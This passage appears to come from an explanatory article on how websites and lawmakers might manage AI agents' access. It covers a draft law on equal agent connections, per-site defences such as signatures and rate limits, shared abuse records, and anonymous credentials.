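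Warner's draft guards against this by requiring a platform that connects its own agent to its services to offer competitors an equivalent connection. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must explain why and report the refusal to the FTC, which can overrule it. These rules would help small agent companies, although large ones can more easily afford to keep up with registration, security standards and appeals.

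### What a site can do alone

A single site can limit requests, charge for heavy use, require approval for automated accounts or, as curl does, cap the number of open submissions. Joost recommends that site owners check agents' signatures, set limits for each identity and offer agents an official connection, perhaps with a paid tier for heavier use. Only the signatures depend on a shared standard, which already exists.

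But a site that protects itself may only send abusers elsewhere. When China's domain registry protected itself, spammers moved from .cn to .ru. To catch someone who sends only ten false claims to each shop, shops would have to share their records of false claims. They would also need common identifiers, since they couldn't match the records of an agent that uses a different name at every shop. Bonds, compulsory insurance and any duty on large platforms to admit agents require a law, and a national law would cover only some of the world's sites and agents.

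The anonymous credentials that Cloudflare is working on need shared standards too. Sites would have to be able to choose which issuers to trust and drop unreliable ones, and browsers and agents would need a common way to present the credentials. If such efforts fail and current defences stop working, Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing any content. Each site could do this on its own, and if enough did, people would have to log in to read much of the web.
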